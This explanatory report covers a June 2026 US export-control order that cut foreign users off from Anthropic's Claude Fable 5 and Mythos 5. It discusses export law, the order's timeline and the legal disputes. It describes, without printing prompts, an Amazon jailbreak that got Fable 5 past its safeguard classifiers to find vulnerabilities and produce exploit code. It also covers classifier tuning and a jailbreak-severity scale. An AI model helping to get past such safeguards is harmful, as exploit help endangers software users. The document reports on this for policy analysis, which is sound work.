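# How governments can cut off foreign customers from frontier AI models

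## How foreign customers reach a frontier model and who can stop them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Companies and public bodies around the world use these models to write software, look for security holes and work through documents, but very few countries produce them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the United States and China's combined share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent.

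A customer anywhere else therefore depends on a foreign company and on the government whose laws it must obey. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off worldwide. The US government has several other ways to get a similar result, and a company can also cut customers off for its own reasons.

### Hosted access and held weights

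How easily anyone can cut a customer off depends mostly on where the model's weights are. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy.

Most customers never hold the weights. They have hosted access, which means they type into an app or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. The developer can close one account, block a country, withdraw one model or shut down the whole service, either by choice or on a government's orders. This takes hours at most. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The two affected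 models were offline that night, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Developers have much less control over exactly whom they exclude. A billing or IP address gives a fair idea of where a customer is, but it does not show the user's citizenship. An order aimed at foreigners can therefore cut off Americans too.

Many customers get the same models through a cloud company, such as Amazon, which sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock. The customer signs with Amazon, pays Amazon and can often choose the region where Amazon's servers handle its requests. Both Amazon and Anthropic can then cut off the customer's access. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a page that tracks service outages, preserves the notice Amazon posted about four hours after the June order. Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke the two models "for all users in all regions", so choosing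 a data centre closer to home gave customers no protection.

Some customers do not know they depend on a given model. It may be built into a sales platform, coding tool or automated agent bought from a third company, and that product may switch to the newest model automatically. For this reason, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings. A cut-off reaches these indirect customers as fast as it reaches the developer's direct customers.

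A customer that runs a model's weights on its own machines is much harder to cut off. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Once a customer has the file, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese or US government can switch off that copy remotely. The customer's own government could still forbid its use, and the developer can stop publishing new versions. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models, which would leave foreign users with a working model that slowly falls behind newer ones.

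Two cases complicate this picture. First, a model of Kimi K3's size needs so much hardware that many customers will run it on rented servers, and the servers' owner can end the rental. The customer can then move its copy elsewhere, which a user of Claude cannot do. Second, some proprietary software is installed at the customer's site but stops working unless the vendor renews a licence key. Under US export rules, if the government later imposes a licence requirement on the software, new keys need a licence too. A proprietary model delivered on those terms would presumably stop working at the next renewal.

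### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology.

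The EAR cover a very wide range of items, but most can be exported without a licence. *Part 734*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chapter on scope, makes every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world "subject to the EAR", apart from certain exclusions such as published information. This gives BIS jurisdiction, but an exporter needs a licence only where another part of the rules requires one. For example, a desk lamp made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can normally ship it to France without a licence.

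Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For example, Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, is on the control list, and a seller who wants to send it to China must apply to BIS. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse such applications. It now decides case by case and requires a US laboratory to test the chips first. This change in policy greatly improved the seller's chances, although the item and destination were the same. A licence requirement is therefore not quite a ban, but it works as one if the agency does not intend to grant licences.

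The penalties, which can be administrative or criminal, fall on the exporter. The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country, so a German distributor who resells an American chip to a buyer in China "reexports" it and may need a US licence. A customer who only sends questions to a server usually has nothing to resell. The provider therefore bears the legal risk, and if it faces prosecution, it has a strong reason to cut off service before disputing whether it has to.

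#### Foreign persons and deemed exports

Orders of the June 2026 kind apply to "foreign persons", a category that depends little on where somebody is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees. Everyone else counts as foreign, including tourists, students and businesspeople in the United States. For example, an Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa is a foreign person, but would not be if she held a green card. The category also covers organisations, such as a company formed under French law.

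An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". For example, if an American organisation passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, officials may treat this as an export to China, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*. Boston College's *Key Definitions* says that a demonstration, briefing or site visit can be enough.

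Ordinary deemed-export controls classify people by the country where they most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residence. An Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, so the exporter needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to Britain. These controls usually let nationals of friendly states through. An order that covers all foreign persons makes no distinction by country, and it applies to the developer's own foreign staff as well as customers abroad.

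The deemed-export rule applies only when someone releases "technology" or source code. Lawyers dispute whether a model's reply to a prompt counts as such a release.

### A letter to one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. It can also send a single company an "is-informed letter", informing it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The new requirement applies only to the recipient, not to competitors who received no letter. According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter sets out what it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to submit them. A recipient who goes ahead without a licence violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), just as if it had broken a published rule.

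The best-known early use concerned chips. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", for any future export of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, according to a securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). The legal ground was an unacceptable risk that the chips would end up with military users. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) described letters of this type as rare. BIS followed with general rules on advanced chips in October. In April 2025 the government again went to Nvidia directly, to bar sales to China of the H20, which the company had designed to comply with the earlier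 limits. Nvidia expected the new curbs to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025).

This approach appeals to the government because it is fast. BIS does not have to publish a proposal and collect comments, and it may not have to consult other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

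Outsiders, by contrast, have very little information. After the chip letters went out, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, asked why some firms had apparently received letters and others had not, and why some seemed to have grace periods. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that he demanded that BIS give the correspondence to Congress. A foreign customer is even less able to find out than a congressman, because it doesn't receive the letter and may first notice a problem when the product is no longer available.

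The same instrument is much harsher on customers of hosted models than on buyers of chips. The 2022 letter blocked only future exports, so Chinese buyers kept the A100s already in their data centres. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to keep, because the provider supplies it afresh with every request, so a stop on future supply ends all use at once. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that these legal powers were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is continuously available to anyone who can call it.

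### The routes to a cut-off

An export order to one company is the most abrupt of seven routes by which a foreign customer can end up without a model.

| Route | Who acts | On whom the duty falls |
|---|---|---|
| Company-specific export order | Commerce Department, by is-informed letter | The company that receives the letter |
| General export rule | BIS, by published regulation | Every exporter of the items covered |
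| Review before release | White House and federal agencies | The developer, which takes part voluntarily |
| Allocation among allies | US government, in talks with developers and allied governments | The developer, which admits approved customers only |
| Supplier designation | Defense Department | Official buyers, who must drop or limit the supplier |
| Sanctions | Treasury Department | US companies and individuals who deal with the target |
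| Company decision | The developer or the cloud company | Nobody, beyond what the contract promises |

The routes differ in how directly they affect foreign customers. Sanctions can target a customer by name, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's measures against Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. A supplier designation governs only what the US government buys, so it would affect a customer in Madrid only by damaging the supplier. General export rules have so far mattered less for models than for chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

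The word "voluntarily" in the table needs some caution. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government over new models. On 26 June a developer other than Anthropic announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of "trusted partners", organisations whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) discusses this alongside the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier. As far as the public record shows, the developer had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a competitor.

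A government can also use several of these routes against one company at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* lists a supply-chain-risk designation, bans on federal use and the June export controls, all directed at Anthropic. Lifting the export controls on 30 June did not change the designation.

### Losing access, never getting it, and having data disclosed

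Public debate about dependence on American AI tends to confuse three different things that can happen to a customer. One is losing a service already in use, which is sudden and obvious to everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe companies that had built the two Anthropic models into their daily work and lost access in the middle of tasks.

A foreign customer that never receives a new model suffers no outage. It keeps using last year's version while a trusted partner elsewhere uses a better one, and it may have no contractual grounds for complaint, since nobody promised it the new model. This kind of exclusion is harder to measure than a cutoff, but it may well be more common, because a government or company can more easily withhold a model from the start than take it back from people who already rely on it.

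In compelled disclosure, a government orders a provider to hand over a customer's data, such as stored files or the prompts it has sent. Unlike a cutoff, this leaves the service running, and the customer may not find out. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who wrote that states at the hubs of global networks can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

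Different risks call for different precautions. A contract with a second supplier helps a customer whose first supplier stops service, but it also gives the customer's data to another company that may be ordered to disclose it. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines protects against both a remote shutdown and an order to an outside provider, but it doesn't provide access to a closed model that the developer never offered.

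## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted partners look for flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like attempted hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be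 some way from anything dangerous.

The government knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people who said that agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it days before release. Any approval can only have been informal, because the executive order of 2 June gave the government no power to stop a model.

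### The call and the letter

The events leading to the order began with Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells its models. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and had told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought up the finding and the officials suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a worry. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

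Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ on when the government first spoke to Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the new model. Anthropic's side describes an unexpected call in the early afternoon, which the company's source put at 1 pm Eastern Time. People briefed on the discussions put it at 1:15 pm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe.

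The 90-minute deadline, which was apparently for Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, passed by about 2:45 pm with the models still online. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect on receipt. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Some reports conflate the 90-minute deadline with the letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the "is-informed" letter, which required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to all destinations worldwide" or to foreign persons anywhere. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would end up with the models. The Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not specify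 which military uses the department had in mind. Customers could not read the letter until Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Several export-control lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue such an order.

### Why Americans lost the models too

The order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company wrote afterwards that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Because the order took effect immediately, there was no time to build one. A dependable check would presumably have meant collecting passports or immigration papers from every user, including each employee with a login to a business account, since an American bank or hospital may well employ foreign nationals. With criminal penalties for mistakes, cutting off all users was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

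Press accounts made the order sound even broader than it was. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, described it as limiting the models to US citizens. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained in a *New York Times* article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that Canadians with green cards could not use leading American models while AI chips could go to China. The Harvard Law Review, however, reads the letter as using the ordinary definition in the export rules, which treats permanent residents like citizens. On that reading, Canadians with green cards would have been entitled to keep using Fable 5, but customers would have been harder to sort because checking for a US passport would not have identified everyone allowed access.

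The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If the company had kept the models running for Americans, it would have had to deny some of its engineers access to them while the government wanted a safeguard repaired.

Anthropic chose to comply by cutting off all users, although the published terms did not require it. This gave the administration what officials had asked for by telephone that afternoon. An order about foreigners therefore had the effect of a general recall, which the government had no obvious legal tool to impose.

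### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been public for less than four days when it became unavailable, so few customers can have built much on it. During the roughly eighteen days it was unavailable, they could still use older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have used it. Estimates of lost work or money are much harder to find. The best-documented losses are in computer security, where the models were most useful.

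Foreign governments were among the customers that lost access. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when it had to start assessing how the order affected it. Officials in Tokyo who had planned to use the models for cyber defence began widening their contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the decision "baffling". Many of the allied governments that lost access had already been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

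Private security teams also objected. By Sunday, 14 June, more than 80 executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) put the number at roughly 100 a day later. The signatories argued that the ban took a tool from people who repair software while leaving attackers with all their other tools. The argument has some merit, but *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also notes that the abilities that help a defender find a flaw help an attacker find it too.

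Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn, it warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

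### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and that the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The two sides disagree about almost everything else. The government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until recently the White House's AI adviser, who set out the administration's version on X on 13 June.

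| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave a user | Dangerous hacking capabilities | Help with routine defensive security work |
| Whether rival models posed the same risk | No, because none passed the bar that Mythos had set | Yes, because weaker public models produced the same results |
| How Anthropic responded | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company was willing to talk and asked what the concern was |
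| What a developer can be expected to do | Repair the safeguard, or pause access until it has | Make bypasses narrow or costly, since nobody can yet prevent them all |

To support its claim about rival models, Anthropic reported tests showing that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single piece of exploit code produced an equivalent demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

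These tests do not fully address the officials' concern. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had actually produced with what other models could produce. The officials seem to have been comparing the models themselves, because a hole in the safeguards matters more if the model behind them is more dangerous. Anthropic replies that the technique never reached the abilities unique to Mythos. The strength of that reply depends largely on how much further someone could have pushed the technique. Amazon is best placed to know, but it declined to discuss its findings.

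The evidence about what the Amazon report contained favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report. That caution does not apply to several people familiar with the government's discussions who spoke to the *New York Times* for the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They called Amazon's document misleading and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

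Anthropic's statement on the night of 12 June mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not exploit code, which the company disclosed only in its fuller account of 30 June. Within three weeks, Anthropic had repaired the safeguard by training a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The repair lends some support to the complaint of one person familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. However, the government had offered 90 minutes, and security experts had said that such a repair takes weeks.

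Officials also disagreed about what would end the ban. One said that a patch could be enough. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger from foreign military intelligence, which a patch would reduce but not remove. All three concerns may have been genuine, but they implied very different delays for customers deciding whether to wait or switch suppliers.

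Some observers suspected that the real motive was the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but the same weekend Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that events were proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company, which made the denial less convincing.

### The report of Chinese access

On 13 June, Albergotti reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) qualified the claim with "if confirmed". On 15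 June, the outlet's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gave the suspicion as the reason for the order, without that qualification.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a *Washington Post* report that traced the order to a customer Anthropic itself had given access. In the spring, Anthropic had opened an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 12 American companies and then to about 40 more. As demand from abroad grew, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 others also had access, and reportedly took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

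A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that officials had considered export controls at that point but held off because Anthropic had revoked the access. Some news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, all three of South Korea's large operators denied any connection with the order.

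The original claim therefore did not hold up, since no public evidence shows a Chinese group using Mythos. Only an official suspicion about one Korean customer remains, and that customer's access had apparently ended before Fable 5 came out. The affair may still have mattered, because it reportedly damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before the launch, though people familiar with the matter said it had no part in the decision on 12 June. If both reports are right, some officials already had export controls in mind when Jassy called, which would help explain how the government produced such an unusual letter in a day.

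### Readmission, then release

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Monday, 15 June, they met with officials at the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The next visible development came ten days later.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Access for these employees depended on where they worked, so nobody had to check their nationality. This avoided the problem that had caused the worldwide shutdown. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back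 online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mayer Brown cites Anthropic's description of them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The second letter changed nothing for customers abroad. Foreign members of Glasswing still had no access, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed organisation could not count on staying on it. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first.

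The controls ended on Tuesday, 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own apps and API. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services, and its announcement gave no date for that. Foreign Glasswing partners no longer faced a licence requirement for Mythos 5, but their access still depended on talks between Anthropic and Washington. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on wider access for Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

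Fable 5 also returned with the new classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and passes whatever it blocks to the less capable Opus 4.8. Customers everywhere, who had no part in the dispute, now had a somewhat more restrictive service because of it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe a letter in which he wrote that the company would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and would report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

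Anthropic's own announcement goes further and is more specific. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised:

- to give chosen government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand while they run their tests
- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials, and to let the government see its reports on hackers before publication
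- to set up teams for joint research with the government and supply them with computing power
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Only the first of these is expressly confined to such models; the rest apply more generally.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale scores each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Such a scale might have eased the dispute on 12 June, although the Commerce Department has no obligation to follow it.

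According to Thomas and colleagues, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic can protect itself against the second condition by keeping its commitments, but it has no similar protection against the first, because a change of circumstances could be a rival's breakthrough, a diplomatic quarrel or a new view of the risk. Customers are in an even weaker position because they are not parties to the arrangement, and none of the reported terms gives them notice or time to move their work elsewhere.

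### What Kessler told Congress

Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in the first week. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking what analysis had come before the order and what "principled distinctions" the department drew between Anthropic's models and other companies' models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public answers in July, when he appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs.

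Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review by distinguishing is-informed letters from licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their sign-off to tell a company that it must apply for one. Oddly, this means the Commerce Department alone could impose the requirement that shut out every foreign customer, even though an application to supply just one of those customers could go before four departments.

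Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Amazon. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, Kessler said it was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

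That answer is hard to reconcile with the events of the previous month. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI on testing before release, and people briefed on the discussions said that the department's review of Fable had found no significant concerns. If CAISI's assessment was the basis for the order, it must have changed between the launch on Tuesday and the letter on Friday, most likely because of the Amazon report. Kessler may have meant just that officials checked Amazon's claim before acting on it, but they had only about a day to do so.

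Kessler also gave other developers a fairly plain warning at the hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the June executive order was voluntary, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing open rules for all of them. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

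In August, U.S. senators were still pressing the administration about its process and transparency. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says that the Commerce Department used "an infrequently used authority" against Anthropic and cited a national security concern that it did not disclose at the time.

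## Is remote use of a model an export?

The Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic, but customers with hosted access only send prompts and get answers. No court has decided whether that exchange is an export. If it is not, the department probably had no power to cut off most of the foreigners who lost access in June 2026.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order covered any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). To apply those words to an ordinary foreign customer, the government has to establish four things:

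1. The provisions that Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world.
2. The models, or something they produce, are "technology" or software that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can control.
3. A customer who uses a model remotely receives an export of that technology or software.
4. No exclusion applies, such as the one for published material.

All four are open to challenge, and the third is the hardest to defend.

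### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied first on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item is meant for the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few heavily restricted states such as Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b) lets BIS extend the requirement by letter to "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to those services. The rule covers any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so it could apply even though neither model was on the Commerce Control List.

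But Canada, France and Japan are not on that list. The Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd for an order against all foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that letters of this kind usually concern particular buyers, such as Chinese chip companies with suspected weapons links.

The government's best answer is that diversion can start in any country. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Toronto, and the rule covers the listed countries' services "wherever located". Since Anthropic could not check who its users were, a ban limited to Russian addresses would have been easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence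 for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The word "specific" is also a problem, because it means very little if it includes every use by every foreigner. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. That policy was written for Russian military intelligence, but it would also have applied to a Canadian hospital that wanted to regain access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's other authority fits a worldwide order better. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, concerns emerging technologies "essential to the national security" and isn't limited to particular countries. Subsection (b)(1) expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is a fair description of an is-informed letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used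 this power before.

The Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several departments to identify the technology together through a process that includes a notice and comment period. The two models were three days old, and the government had not held a comment period on them. It would therefore have to show that an earlier process had identified a broader category that includes them, or argue that an interim control can come before the identification. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the text, which lists interim controls as one way of controlling technology that the departments have already identified.

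Four House members raised this point in their 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters need no such review. That may be right for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817.

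### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export in two ways that matter for AI models. The first is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, in any manner. The second, known as a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The first definition would cover a customer in Toronto, and the second would cover a foreign customer in Boston.

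BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a "release" as either an inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, or an "oral or written" exchange of technology or source code. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that letting a foreigner briefly see a machine is not necessarily a release, because the foreigner may not learn how to build one. "Theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the rule to state more explicitly that an inspection must actually reveal technology, but BIS thought the wording was clear enough.

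In the same document, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", with exceptions for help with missiles and chemical or biological weapons and for servicing items involved in a violation. But it said the rules still apply to technology and software exported in connection with a service. So Anthropic can't avoid the EAR just by calling Claude a service. It also has to show that customers receive nothing the rules control.

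### The weights as the export

Under the simplest theory, the controlled item is the file of weights. According to *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), the EAR define technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export control most clearly because they are the technology itself.

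Even this theory is open to doubt. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not name any item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. The definition of technology does mention "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams, but the firm traces that word to 1996 or earlier, long before anyone could have meant AI models. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, which weights resemble. Object code is the compiled form of a program, which a computer runs and people cannot easily read. The Harvard Law Review nevertheless thinks that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture make up the whole working system.

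The more serious objection is that the theory doesn't cover customers, because they never receive the weights. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign engineers at Anthropic. It might also affect cloud companies such as Amazon. To serve a model from a data centre in Europe, Amazon presumably needs a copy of the weights there, and sending that copy from the United States is an export in the ordinary sense. A licence requirement could therefore stop new copies from going abroad, but it would not stop a customer in Toronto from using a model on a server in Virginia.

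### The answers as the export

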